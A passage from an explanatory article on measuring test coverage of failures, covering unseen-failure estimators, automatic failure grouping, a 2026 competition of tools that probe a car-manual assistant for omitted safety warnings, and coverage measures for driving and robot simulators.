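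With one run per combination, some of these differences could be luck. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) points out that seeing no failure in a limited number of attempts does not mean the failure probability is zero. If a model and prompt trigger a failure mode in 30% of runs, one run misses it 70% of the time, and three runs all miss it 34% of the time. Tigulla and Vieira recommend treating results from single runs as hypotheses.

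The runs also differ in the number of tests. Under GuidedFewShot in the Astronomy Shop, Qwen2.5 Coder triggered eight failure modes with 60 tests, and Llama triggered three with 12.

### What the list leaves out

Qwen2.5 Coder scored 100% because its three runs triggered every listed failure mode. The list came from the 18 Astronomy Shop runs themselves, so it depends on which models took part. Only Qwen2.5 Coder triggered the failure caused by a negative month on a credit card. Without that model, the list would have 13 modes, and Llama's coverage across all its prompts would rise from 12/14 (86%) to 12/13 (92%) with the same tests.

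One run found a fifteenth failure. A test from Llama, under GuidedFewShot, ordered a quantity one larger than the largest whole number the program could store. The number wrapped round to a negative value and the server failed. Tigulla and Vieira left this failure off the list to keep the denominator the same for every run, and because only the GuidedFewShot runs had the background knowledge to find it. This reasoning is weak because they built the rest of the list from whatever the runs found. With the fifteenth failure included, Qwen2.5 Coder's coverage would be 14/15, or 93%, and no model would have covered every failure.

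A list of failure modes compiled after the tests have run is still useful for comparing runs on the same shop, because every run is scored against the same total. A run that finds five modes does better than one that finds two, whether the true total is 9 or 90. But a score of 100% doesn't show that the tests covered every failure mode, because the list may be missing some.

The list is also limited to aborts, in which the server reports an error, because the study detects no other class on the CRASH scale that robustness researchers use (catastrophic, restart, abort, silent, hindering). Each failure mode has equal weight, and 10 of the Astronomy Shop's 14 concern checkout, so checkout makes up 71% of the coverage score. A prompt that tests checkout thoroughly can therefore score well while neglecting the rest of the shop.

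### Estimating how many types remain unseen

Ecologists have a similar problem when they survey a forest and want to know how many species they missed. Their methods rely on the rarest species they saw. If many species turned up only once, there are probably others that didn't turn up at all.

The Good-Turing estimate gives the missing mass, which is the probability that the next test reveals a type nobody has seen:

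missing mass ≈ f₁ ÷ n

Here f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and n is the number of tests. Böhme applied this to the week-long test of an image library described earlier, in which a program called a fuzzer generated the inputs and the types were paths through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared only once, so the next input had about a 7 in a million chance of taking a new path. After a day the chance was below 1 in a million.

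Missing mass measures how often new types will appear, not how many there are. For the number of types, the statistician Anne Chao devised an estimate that suits data recording only whether each run found a type. It is known as Chao2:

estimated total = S_obs + ((m − 1)/m) × Q₁² ÷ (2Q₂)

S_obs is the number of types observed, m the number of runs, Q₁ the number of types found in exactly one run, and Q₂ the number found in exactly two. If Q₂ is zero, Q₁(Q₁ − 1)/2 replaces the fraction Q₁² ÷ (2Q₂).

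The formula comes from a simple case. Suppose there are K types, and each has the same probability p of turning up in a run. The expected numbers of types found in no run, one run and two runs are

E₀ = K(1 − p)ᵐ

E₁ = K × m × p(1 − p)ᵐ⁻¹

E₂ = K × [m(m − 1)/2] × p²(1 − p)ᵐ⁻²

Dividing E₁² by 2E₂ cancels the p² and leaves m/(m − 1) times E₀. Multiplying by (m − 1)/m gives E₀, the number of types that appeared in no run. The tester doesn't need to know K or p. If some types are rarer than others, the formula tends to give too low a total, so statisticians treat the result as a lower bound.

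Shakespeare's vocabulary shows how large the correction can be. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how Efron and Thisted treated his known works as a sample of the words he knew. The works contain 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 appear once and 4,343 appear twice. Applying the same formula to words instead of runs gives 14,376² ÷ (2 × 4,343), or about 23,800 words that he knew but did not use.

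The result for the microservice data is very different. Tigulla and Vieira do not state how many runs triggered each mode, but they report which modes each model missed, which shows that at least two runs triggered every mode on both lists. Q₁ is therefore 0, and Chao2 estimates 9 modes in TeaStore and 14 in the Astronomy Shop, with none missing.

The fifteenth failure shows that the second estimate is too low. Adding it makes S_obs 15 and Q₁ 1. Q₂ is between 2 and 4, and taking it as 2 gives

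15 + (17/18) × 1² ÷ (2 × 2) = 15.2

The estimate still allows for very few unseen modes, partly because of the study's design. Chao2 assumes that runs are independent, but the two Structured runs in the Astronomy Shop triggered the same seven modes because the prompt specified what to send. None of those seven could therefore count as a mode found in only one run.

### How reliable the estimates are

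Böhme's example shows how much an estimate can change. After 12 hours the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once and 70 twice, which gives an estimated total of about 6,370 and the 78% coverage mentioned earlier. But by the end of the week the fuzzer had found only 5,392 paths and new ones had become very rare, so the early estimate was probably too high. The estimate after one day, about 5,200, was too low. Böhme attributes much of the error in such estimates to the fuzzer building new inputs from old ones that reached new code, which keeps changing the probability of finding each path. In his experiments on six programs, the errors shrank as testing continued.

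Kuznetsov, Gambi and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Frequency Based Statistical Models for Estimating Killable Mutants*, are more critical. They tried twelve estimators on ten Java projects, using the number of existing tests that exposed each mutant (a deliberately faulty copy of a program) to predict how many mutants tests could expose. To check the estimates, the researchers spent six months manually classifying 1,016 mutants that the developers' tests had missed, and judged that tests could expose all but 42 of them. Chao's estimator gave usable results for eight projects, but its 95% confidence interval overlapped the one from manual classification for only one. None of the other estimators was reliable either.

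A lower bound can fall below the true value without being wrong, but their finding that the estimate depends on the sampling unit is harder to excuse. Java programmers group test methods into classes, and counting either methods or classes should give about the same estimate. For Chao's estimator, the intervals from the two units overlapped in only 2 of 15 usable comparisons. In the microservice study, counting each of the 663 tests as a unit instead of each of the 38 runs could likewise change Q₁ and Q₂, and therefore the estimate.

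Kuznetsov and colleagues point out that checking 100 mutants by hand gives an estimate within 2% of the true value. This is a good alternative for mutants, which a tester can list and sample, but it doesn't work for unseen failure modes because nobody has a list of them.

Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) propose a fairer test in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*. They plan to generate large artificial programs, where the parts an input can reach are known in advance, and compare the estimates with the truth. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) presents an estimate of missing mass with far less bias than Good-Turing, but a better formula can't make up for runs that were never a random sample. For a study like the one on web shops, the estimate is most useful as a warning, because a large Q₁ is good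 evidence that the list is incomplete, but a Q₁ of zero is only weak evidence that it is complete.

### Grouping failures automatically

All these counts depend on deciding which failures are the same. Tigulla and Vieira could check their failure modes by hand, but tools that send thousands of requests need a program to do it. In *RESTberus* (2026), Toniutti, Baldo and colleagues measured how well such programs work. They ran six testing tools on two applications, with 41 and 7 microservices, and sampled 21,997 pairs of failures. A grouping rule had to classify each pair as the same or different.

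One existing rule groups failures by comparing the text of their error messages, so it merges distinct failures when a service replaces every error from the services behind it with the same generic message. Another groups all failures of the same operation, such as "add to cart", but one operation may call several services that fail for different reasons.

The new rule also uses traces, which record the path of a request from service to service. If two failures both have traces, the rule treats them as the same only when the traces are compatible and the messages are similar. If neither has a trace, the rule compares their operations. It never merges a failure that has a trace with one that doesn't.

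| Grouping rule | Correct on all 21,997 pairs | Correct on 346 pairs labelled by people |
|---|---|---|
| Message text | 74.1% | 77.5% |
| Operation | 77.4% | 79.8% |
| Traces, with text or operation | 87.1% | 92.2% |

Language models labeled the full set, and their labels matched human labels on 87.9% of the 346 pairs. Some of the new rule's apparent mistakes may therefore be labeling errors. The rule can also be accurate on pairs and still miscount failure types, because one wrong match can merge two large groups.

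Grouping errors affect estimates of unseen types too. If a program splits one failure type into two, it can create types that seem to occur only once. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* addresses the same problem in biology, where mistakes in reading DNA distort the count of species seen once. Chao2 squares Q₁, the number of types seen once, so doubling it quadruples the estimated number of unseen types.

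Grouping failures by endpoint alone would give three types in each web shop. The Structured prompt's coverage would then rise from 22% to 67% in TeaStore and from 50% to 100% in the Astronomy Shop. Some of the published modes may be split too finely. In TeaStore, a product number made of letters and an empty one both cause a parsing error at the same endpoint, so one repair might fix both.

Traces could also show whether the checkout errors on the Astronomy Shop's list were caused by the damaged input. Two services that checkout relies on, currency and shipping, timed out on every request, so a checkout error may reflect that outage instead. Toniutti and colleagues found that on average 11.7% of the distinct failures a tool exposed arose in a service behind the one under test. The share could be much higher in the Astronomy Shop because of the outage.

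Tigulla and Vieira classified the ten checkout modes by what each test tried to damage, so the figures for those modes are closer to targeted coverage than to triggered coverage. One checkout test succeeded, which they take as partial evidence that the checkout service validates its inputs independently. If the outage caused all ten checkout errors, damaged input triggered only four of the 14 modes.

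## A car-manual assistant: failure rate and failure coverage in one competition

The list of failure modes for the two web shops came from the tests themselves. A 2026 competition scored testing tools against two lists, one fixed before the tests ran and one compiled afterwards, and the tools ranked differently on each. The organisers picked the winner by averaging both coverage scores with the hit rate.

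The competition was part of DeepTest, a workshop at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) in April 2026. Entrants tested an assistant that answers drivers' questions about their car. It finds passages in the owner's manual and uses a language model to write an answer from them, but it sometimes leaves out the manual's safety warnings. For example, a driver who asks how to switch on adaptive cruise control in bad weather may not learn that the weather can make it malfunction. Each entrant wrote a program to find questions that lead the assistant to omit a warning.

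### The tools and the test runs

Nine teams registered and four submitted a tool:

- ATLAS keeps a record of the warnings it has tried and uses it to steer towards new failures. It also adds hesitations such as "um" or drops words, as people do when they speak.
- Exida invents a situation, then something the driver wants, and has a language model write a question aimed at a particular warning.
- Warnless returns more often to warnings that the assistant has already left out.
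- CRISP combines ready-made phrases with a risky condition, such as an icy road.

The organisers added a random baseline, in which a language model writes questions about randomly chosen warnings. For a warning about child seats, the baseline's question was how to install the seat when the backrest is tilted, while Exida's came from a driver rushing to the airport with a child in freezing weather.

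The organisers used two assistants, an open-source one that entrants could practise on and an industrial one from BMW. They combined each assistant with the manuals of two car models and with two language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-Chat, which made eight configurations. Each tool had six two-hour runs on each configuration. The organisers' software rejected questions that had 25 words or more, contained non-English words, or nearly repeated an earlier question. Another language model judged whether each answer left out a warning it should have given.

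### Three scores and a total

*DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* defines three scores:

warnings ignored = (warnings the assistant left out at least once) ÷ (warnings in the manual)

failure rate = (failing questions) ÷ (all questions)

failure coverage = (clusters containing at least one of the tool's failures) ÷ (all clusters)

The total is the plain average of the three. The first score is triggered coverage of a fixed list, with each warning as a failure type. The failure rate is the hit rate. Failure coverage is also triggered coverage, but its failure types are clusters of similar failing questions. As with the misclassified images earlier, a program forms the clusters:

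1. The organisers pool the failing questions from all the tools. Each question becomes a list of numbers, so that similar questions lie close together.
2. A program called k-means divides the questions into k clusters. It starts with k centres, assigns each question to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its questions, and repeats until the clusters stop changing.
3. The silhouette method, explained below, chooses k.
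4. The organisers count the clusters that each tool reaches. They repeat the clustering ten times, since k-means can give a different result each time.

The silhouette method scores how well each question fits its cluster. Let a be the question's average distance to the others in its cluster, and b its average distance to the questions in the nearest other cluster. Then

silhouette = (b − a) ÷ max(a, b)

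A question with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 scores 0.6. A score near 1 means the question fits its cluster well, a score near 0 means it lies between two clusters, and a negative score suggests it is in the wrong cluster. The program tries many values of k and compares their average scores.

The organisers took this procedure from *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023), which accepts a larger k only if its silhouette score is at least 20% higher than the best so far. For example, if five clusters have the best score so far, 0.40, eight clusters must score at least 0.48. The rule filters out random fluctuations but favours fewer clusters, and a tool can reach a few broad clusters more easily than many narrow ones. The organisers don't say whether they kept the 20% rule or how many clusters they found.

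### Random questions reached the most clusters

Exida had the highest failure rate, 57%. ATLAS had the best failure coverage of the submitted tools, 0.83, and won with a total of 0.59. The organisers publish only a total for the random baseline, so the first three columns of the table below show averages of the detailed results over the eight configurations (author's calculation). All figures in the table are percentages.

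| Tool | Warnings ignored | Failure rate | Failure coverage | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 54.0 | 42.5 | 83.5 | 59 |
| Exida | 35.6 | 57.1 | 78.8 | 57 |
| Warnless | 41.6 | 43.4 | 80.8 | 55 |
| Random | 41.0 | 28.1 | 85.4 | 51 |
| CRISP | 37.8 | 28.4 | 66.9 | 44 |

The random baseline covered slightly more clusters than ATLAS, although the assistant failed on only 28% of the baseline's questions. The baseline had or tied for the highest failure coverage in six of the eight configurations. But it exposed only 41% of the warnings, compared with 54% for ATLAS, which exposed the largest share in all eight.

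Exida illustrates the familiar trade-off. It made the assistant fail most often, yet exposed the smallest share of the warnings.

### Why the two coverage scores disagree

Suppose a manual has 12 warnings, four each about child seats, tyres and cruise control, and the clusters happen to match these three topics. The first tool exposes one warning from each topic, so it scores 3/12 (25%) on warnings and 3/3 (100%) on clusters. The second exposes all the warnings about child seats and tyres. It scores 8/12 (67%) on warnings and 2/3 (67%) on clusters, so it beats the first tool on warnings but loses on clusters.

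Something like this probably explains the random baseline's result. Questions about randomly chosen warnings soon touch every broad topic in the manual. But when the assistant rarely leaves out a particular warning, it takes repeated questions about that warning to expose the omission, and random selection repeats them only by chance.

Real clusters may not match topics, because they depend on how the question is worded. Two questions about the same warning can fall into different clusters if one mentions an icy road and the other an airport. A tool can therefore gain coverage by varying the wording of its questions, even if they expose failures involving the same warning.

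The warnings score is easier to interpret. ATLAS scored 54%, which means that in an average two-hour run, it got the assistant to leave out just over half of the manual's warnings at least once each. BMW's engineers could look up which warnings were left out and decide which matter most. The score also wouldn't change if another tool entered the competition.

Like other triggered coverage, though, it depends on the system as well as the tests. When BMW's assistant switched from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-Chat, ATLAS's score fell from 57% to 33% with one manual and from 60% to 32% with the other. The most likely reason is that the assistant left out fewer warnings. This dependence on the system makes 100% an unrealistic target, but it doesn't affect comparisons between tools on the same assistant.

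An 85% share of clusters means little until someone reads the clusters. Two of the organisers did this in earlier work on BMW's navigation assistant. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (*STELLAR*, 2026) clustered failures by the assistant's answer instead of by the question, read 100 failures from each cluster and named nine types. These included mistaking the driver's language and returning an empty answer. An expert in testing such systems considered all nine realistic, and earlier testing had missed two of them.

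Their search tool, also called STELLAR, found between 48% and 91% of the failures of each type, and the other methods found the rest. STELLAR therefore found failures of all nine types, as did the other methods combined, so coverage of the named types would have been 100% for both and would not have shown a difference between them.

Clusters can also be misnamed. A follow-up by Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, lists six failure types for an assistant that controls windows, lights and heating, including unrequested actions and false confirmations. The examples for these two types contain the same answer from the assistant, word for word. In the first example, the driver hasn't mentioned the windows or headlights. In the second, the same request continues with a complaint about both, so the first is probably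 a shortened copy and doesn't show an unrequested action.

### Averaging failure rate with coverage

An average treats a point of failure rate as worth a point of coverage. The organisers weighted the scores equally because they had no reason to prefer one, but in close contests the choice of weights decides the winner. The next table shows the totals, as percentages, under four sets of weights, using the open-source assistant with GPT-4o-mini and the first manual. In this configuration, ATLAS had the highest warnings score (61%), Exida the highest failure rate (65%) and the random baseline the highest failure coverage (79%).

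| Weights | ATLAS | Warnless | Exida | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 62.3 | 62.3 | 54.7 | 54.3 |
| Half on warnings, a quarter on each of the others | 62.0 | 59.5 | 50.8 | 53.0 |
| Half on failure rate, a quarter on each of the others | 59.8 | 61.3 | 57.3 | 49.5 |
| Half on failure coverage, a quarter on each of the others | 65.3 | 66.3 | 56.0 | 60.5 |

With equal weights, ATLAS and Warnless tie. ATLAS wins if warnings count for half of the total, and Warnless wins if failure rate or failure coverage does. Exida wins only if failure rate counts for more than about 68% (with the rest split evenly), and the random baseline wins only if failure coverage counts for at least about 93%.

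The choice of scores matters as much as their weights. If the organisers had averaged only failure rate and failure coverage over all eight configurations, Exida would have won with 68%, ahead of ATLAS with 63%.

Equal weights also don't give the scores equal influence. Average failure rates ranged over 29 points, while failure coverage ranged over only 7 points excluding CRISP, so coverage had little effect on the order of the other four.

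Failure rate probably should not have counted towards the total. In the call for entries on ICSE's *DeepTest 2026* (2026), the organisers proposed to rank tools on measures such as the number and variety of ignored warnings and the variety of the questions, but did not mention failure rate. A high rate saves time and money when each test is expensive, but the two-hour limit already rewards tools that use their time well. A tool that exposes 60% of the warnings in two hours is surely more useful than one that exposes 40%, even if more of its questions cause no failure.

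Other evaluations avoid averaging. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track* (2023), from a contest for tools that test driving software, uses a single count of failures with diverse features. In their follow-up, Sorokin and colleagues plot diversity against the number of failures and mark each method that no other method beats on both. Applied to the three average scores in the car-manual competition, this comparison would eliminate only CRISP, so it can't choose a winner, but it shows the trade-off.

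A minimum standard, like the one in Jailbreak Distillation, would produce a winner. If tools had to expose at least half of the warnings on average, only ATLAS would qualify. If they had to reach 80% of the clusters, Warnless would beat ATLAS on failure rate by about one point.

### Unequal numbers of tests

The tools had a two-hour limit but no fixed number of questions. CRISP found the most failures, 898, followed by Warnless with 778. Dividing these counts by the tools' average failure rates suggests that CRISP ran about 1.8 times as many tests as Warnless. CRISP still came last on clusters, presumably because its ready-made phrases produced similar questions.

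The organisers don't publish the number of failures for the random baseline, so its high failure coverage could come from running more tests. The follow-up study makes this less likely. It tested five systems in 18 combinations of system and language model, again with two hours per run. For each combination and run, Sorokin and colleagues took the smallest number of failures that any method had found and drew that many at random from each method's failures. They repeated the draw 20 times and averaged the share of clusters covered.

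Random testing covered an average of 78% of the clusters, the same as the best of the researchers' own methods, a search that rewards questions unlike those it has already found. A search for failures alone averaged 72%. The gap was wider in some cases, such as when the researchers tested GPT-4o with harmful requests. The search for failures found 216 on average and random testing found 77, but in equal-sized samples, the search covered 58% of the clusters and random testing covered 76%.

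Comparing equal samples is a narrower test than the competition, because it discards most of the failures a productive tool finds. A tester who runs the search keeps all 216 failures. In the earlier STELLAR experiments, which counted every failure, the search and random testing each covered 93% of the clusters for GPT-4o. These percentages can't be compared directly with the later ones, because the follow-up replaced k-means with a method that repeatedly merges the closest groups, and it clustered questions together with their answers.

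### How far to trust the judge

The judge was GPT-4o-mini, so in half of the configurations it judged answers written by the same model. The organisers chose it after a trial on 1,000 pairs of questions and answers, which GPT-4o had generated and people had checked. Its F1 score was 0.824. F1 combines precision, the share of reported failures that are real, with recall, the share of real failures that the judge reports:

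F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The published F1 doesn't show whether the judge tends to raise false alarms or miss failures. A judge with 70% precision and 100% recall has an F1 of 0.824, and so does one with 100% precision and 70% recall. With the first judge, 30% of reported failures would be false alarms, and Exida's true failure rate would be about 40% instead of 57%. With the second, the true failure rate would be about 81%.

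As in the jailbreak benchmark, a single false alarm can inflate triggered coverage, here by wrongly marking a warning as ignored. A tool that asks more questions therefore gains more coverage from the judge's mistakes.

Some answers are hard for anyone to judge. Exida's child-seat question asks whether the driver can pull over to check the seat, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the answer needs the installation warning.

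### Variation in the coverage score

Across the six runs that the organisers plotted for two configurations, failure coverage varied the most of the three scores and failure rate the least. The random baseline's two-point lead over ATLAS is therefore weak evidence that it covers more clusters. The baseline was ahead in six configurations, tied in one and behind in one. If the two were equally good and the configurations independent, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight. It is safer to conclude that no submitted tool clearly beat random questions on this score.

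Part of the variation could come from the number of clusters. Reaching one more cluster raises coverage by 20 percentage points when there are five clusters, but by only two when there are fifty.

CRISP's results also suggest that a tool may be able to raise its failure coverage by contributing many similar failures. CRISP covered between 50% and 71% in seven configurations but 91% in the eighth, BMW's assistant with GPT-5-Chat and the first manual, where no other tool exceeded 67%. It may have scored so high there because it supplied most of the pooled failures. K-means tends to place more centres where there are more points, so many variations on a few questions can be split into several clusters, and the tool that contributed them gets credit for each. CRISP, which came last overall, won that configuration because of its 91% coverage, although it exposed only 26% of the warnings there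 and ATLAS exposed 33%.

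## Driving and robot simulators: coverage when failures have no fixed categories

The testing tool DoppelTest generated 330 simulated traffic scenarios for a self-driving car, and 52 ended in accidents. Only 4 of the 52 were distinct, and the other 48 repeated them with changes to objects that didn't affect how the car drove. Li, Sifakis and colleagues use this case in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) to argue that accident counts are misleading when nobody checks for repeats. The figures come from their earlier study, *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024).

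DoppelTest's hit rate was 16%, but its coverage is harder to state because there is no list of crash types. Misread digits can be grouped by their right and wrong labels, but a simulated crash is a path, made up of the position and speed of every vehicle at every moment. Moving one car by a centimetre produces a new path, so the number of possible crashes is unlimited, and thousands of them can be variants of one event.

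The 2024 study's tests of Apollo, an open-source autopilot, show that many failures can be variants of a few kinds. The researchers had the car change lanes while they varied its distance from the vehicle ahead and from another vehicle approaching in the new lane. At 20 metres per second, 140 of the 315 combinations they tested ended in failure, but there were only two kinds. In 68 cases the software failed, and in 72 the car stopped partway and blocked the approaching vehicle. A finer grid of distances would have produced more failures without necessarily adding a third kind.

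Similar failures don't always lie close together, either. At 15 metres per second, with the vehicle ahead 50 metres away, the software failed when the approaching vehicle was 60 to 80 metres away. The car waited safely when that distance was 85 to 155 metres, but the software failed again at 160 to 175. A program that groups failures by distance might count two types here, although one fault could cause both.

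### Neighbourhoods instead of categories

One solution is to do without categories and measure how close the generated failures come to the true ones. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, do this in three steps:

1. They run ordinary random simulations until they have 1,000 failures. These are the "true" failures, and they include each kind about as often as it would occur by chance.
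2. They give each true failure a neighbourhood that reaches as far as its k-th nearest true failure, with k = 5.
3. They take 1,000 samples from the method they want to judge and check which neighbourhoods the samples fall into.

Two measures follow, both of which Naeem and colleagues introduced in 2020 to evaluate programs that generate data:

coverage = (true failures with at least one generated failure in their neighbourhood) ÷ (all true failures)

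density = (sum, over the generated failures, of the neighbourhoods each falls into) ÷ (k × generated failures)

Density measures how strongly the generated failures concentrate where true failures are common. It can exceed 1.

Suppose a single number describes each failure, the true failures lie at 1, 2, 4, 11, 12 and 14, and k = 1. The failure at 1 is one unit from its nearest neighbour, so its neighbourhood runs from 0 to 2. The other neighbourhoods run from 1 to 3, 2 to 6, 10 to 12, 11 to 13 and 12 to 16. Three methods generate four tests each:

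| Method | Generated failures | Failure rate | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive | 1.5, 1.6, 1.7, 1.8 | 100% | 8/4 = 2.0 | 2/6 = 33% |
| Varied | 1.5, 5, 11.5 (and one pass) | 75% | 5/3 = 1.7 | 5/6 = 83% |
| Far-fetched | 30, 31, 32, 33 | 100% | 0 | 0% |

The repetitive method has the highest density even though it misses the upper group entirely, so density can't replace coverage. Still, a very low density means that the failures are unlike those that normally occur.

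Even a perfect method, one that draws 1,000 new failures at random from the true distribution, would have an expected coverage of only about 97%. A true failure is uncovered if its five nearest neighbours, among true and generated failures together, are all true ones. With about 1,000 of each, the chance of that is roughly (1/2)⁵, or 3%.

### Where failure rate and coverage part

Delecki and colleagues used these measures to test their own method, DiFS (diffusion-based failure sampling). It trains a diffusion model, the kind of model many image generators use, to produce sequences of disturbances such as sensor errors. In each round, DiFS simulates the sequences, keeps those that bring the system closest to failure, and trains the model on them.

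They compared it with two older methods. Adaptive stress testing trains an agent to choose disturbances that lead to the most likely failure. The cross-entropy method repeatedly fits bell curves to the disturbances that come closest to causing a failure. The table gives averages over five runs for the two hardest problems, a lunar lander that fails if it misses its pad and an F-16 autopilot that should pull up before hitting the ground.

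| System | Method | Failure rate | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | DiFS | 66.7% | 0.65 | 87.6% |
| Lunar lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91.2% | 0.11 | 3.1% |
| Lunar lander | Cross-entropy | 0% | – | – |
| F-16 | DiFS | 68.7% | 0.89 | 98.1% |
| F-16 | Adaptive stress testing | 41.0% | 0.16 | 0.2% |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy | 42.4% | 0.74 | 34.1% |

On the lander, adaptive stress testing had by far the highest failure rate but came near only about 31 of the 1,000 true failures, or 3%. The lander's failures form two groups, which seem to correspond to constant sensor errors that make it drift. Covering one sizeable group well would give a much higher score, so adaptive stress testing must have repeated a narrow range of landings. Its low density suggests that even these landings were unusual.

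On the F-16, DiFS does better on both failure rate and coverage. The 41.0% failure rate for adaptive stress testing has a standard deviation of 49 points, as would happen if two of the five runs produced almost only failures and the other three produced almost none.

Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, extended the method to a car crossing an intersection. The starting positions and speeds vary, and another vehicle arrives from one of four directions. For each direction, they compared failures from the diffusion model with failures from random simulation.

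| Other vehicle comes from | Failure rate, diffusion | Failure rate, cross-entropy | Density, diffusion | Density, cross-entropy | Coverage, diffusion | Coverage, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 21.3% | 0% | 0.90 | – | 80.5% | – |
| North | 0.48% | 1.30% | 0.96 | 0.67 | 89.7% | 47.5% |
| West | 0.94% | 0.69% | 0.87 | 0.77 | 43.1% | 24.1% |
| East | 1.60% | 1.38% | 0.89 | 0.64 | 78.4% | 38.1% |

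The two measures conflict only in the north scenario. There, the cross-entropy method caused crashes 2.7 times as often as the diffusion model but covered about half as many of the true crashes. At those rates, collecting 1,000 crashes would take about 77,000 simulations with cross-entropy and 208,000 with the diffusion model. Wang and colleagues explain that a method that looks for less likely kinds of crash usually wastes more tests. In the west scenario, the diffusion model's density was 0.87 but its coverage was 43%, so its crashes were realistic but missed more than half of the true ones.

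Like the sample coverage that Böhme describes, nearest-neighbour coverage gives more weight to common failures, so a test set could score 88% and still miss several rare kinds.

### Rebuilding categories from recorded crashes

Developers need to know what went wrong to repair a car, and a coverage percentage doesn't show this, so driving testers often remove duplicate failures and sort the rest. *scenoRITA* (2021) groups similar violations with a clustering program whose main setting, epsilon, is the largest distance allowed between two neighbouring points in a group. The researchers then check whether the crashes in a group happened in the same place, in the same way and with the same kind of obstacle. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports unique collisions separately from all collisions and examines the point, speed and angle of impact. Its tool, EVITA, found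 more unique collisions than DoppelTest and a wider range of impact angles. Both tools caused many front collisions and few of other kinds.

Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, go further and rebuild categories from the order of events. They tested two driving controllers on a simulated two-lane highway, where a second car tries to provoke a crash. Their procedure has four steps:

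1. They discard crashes that the second car made unavoidable, for instance by cutting in without leaving a safe distance.
2. They describe each remaining crash by the cars' relative positions and speeds over the last eight time steps. If two crashes are closer than a set threshold, only one counts.
3. They translate each crash into a sequence of event codes, such as 6 for "the other car cuts in", 7 for "the other car slows down in front" and 0 for "nothing notable".
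4. They compare sequences by the number of edits that turn one into the other, link each crash to the most similar ones, and let a program find tightly linked groups.

This reduced about 200 unique failures per controller to about 12 patterns. In one pattern, the car fails to brake when the vehicle in front slows down. In another, it copies the other car's lane change too closely and hits that car from the side. The program assigns every crash to a group, whereas Aghababaeyan and colleagues' method for misclassified images discards outliers. A rare crash therefore stays in the data, but it may go unnoticed in a larger group.

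The comparison still depends partly on timing. Take a crash with the codes 0, 0, 6, 7, in which the other car cuts in and then brakes. If the car cuts in one step earlier, the codes become 0, 6, 0, 7, two edits from the original. If it never brakes, they become 0, 0, 6, 0, one edit from the original. The grouping program would treat the crash without braking as more similar to the original, although most people would say that the crash with the earlier cut-in is the same event.

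Finding more failures did not always mean finding more patterns. Dynasto searches for starting positions and speeds that make a known attack succeed again. At this stage, a genetic algorithm found 31% more failures than random search for one controller. Across both controllers, it found only about 10% more patterns, and the difference was not statistically significant. Humeniuk and colleagues report the number of patterns rather than a share because the total is unknown.

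### Robots that fail to pick things up

Robot testers can list some features of a failure in advance, such as which object the robot was handling, even if they can't list the robot's movements. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) used both the objects and the movements. The researchers tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The models had to pick up one of seven objects, such as an apple or a sponge, in a simulator. The researchers ran 200 tests per model with each method and repeated this ten times.

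Their methods train a simple predictor on the results so far. The "sorted" version lines up new candidate scenes from most to least different from past ones, then runs the first that the predictor expects to fail. The "weighted" version runs the scene with the highest score:

score = α × (predicted chance of failure) + (1 − α) × (distance from earlier scenes)

Distance is scaled from 0 to 1, and α rises from near 0 to 0.85 as testing goes on. Suppose a risky scene has a 90% predicted chance of failure and a distance of 0.2, and an unfamiliar scene has a 40% chance and a distance of 0.9. The unfamiliar scene scores higher when α is 0.25 (0.78 to 0.38), and the risky scene scores higher when α is 0.85 (0.80 to 0.48).

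To check variety, the researchers divided the workspace into regions and measured the share that failing runs reached. They also measured the share of the seven objects that the robot failed to pick up at least once. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Failure rate: random | Sorted | Weighted | Regions with failures: random | Sorted | Weighted | Objects with failures: random | Sorted | Weighted |
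|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7 | 60.0 | 59.6 | 70.8 | 71.3 | 71.1 | 96.1 | 92.9 | 98.6 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6 | 65.3 | 62.8 | 78.2 | 83.0 | 82.5 | 95.7 | 84.8 | 97.1 |
| π₀ | 54.0 | 68.8 | 73.7 | 72.1 | 77.4 | 72.7 | 95.7 | 100 | 100 |
| OpenVLA-7b | 95.3 | 97.0 | 97.5 | 63.2 | 70.1 | 70.1 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 |

The failures found were still varied, with one partial exception. On GR00T, the sorted method had the highest failure rate and reached the most regions, but it exposed failures with fewer objects than random testing did. Kanwal and colleagues suggest that it repeatedly chose objects the robot was likely to fail with. The weighted method avoided this, and its failure rate was only 2.5 percentage points lower.

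The evidence that variety increased is weaker. On GR00T, the sorted method found about 131 failures in 200 tests, and random testing found about 71. Nearly twice as many failures should reach more regions even if they are no more varied, and the gain was under five points. Comparing equal numbers of failures, as the follow-up to the car-manual competition did, would settle this.

*FATE-VLA* also describes GR00T's success rate as dropping from 64.4% to 34.7%, but the lower figure comes from scenes chosen to be hard.

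### When the simulator is at fault

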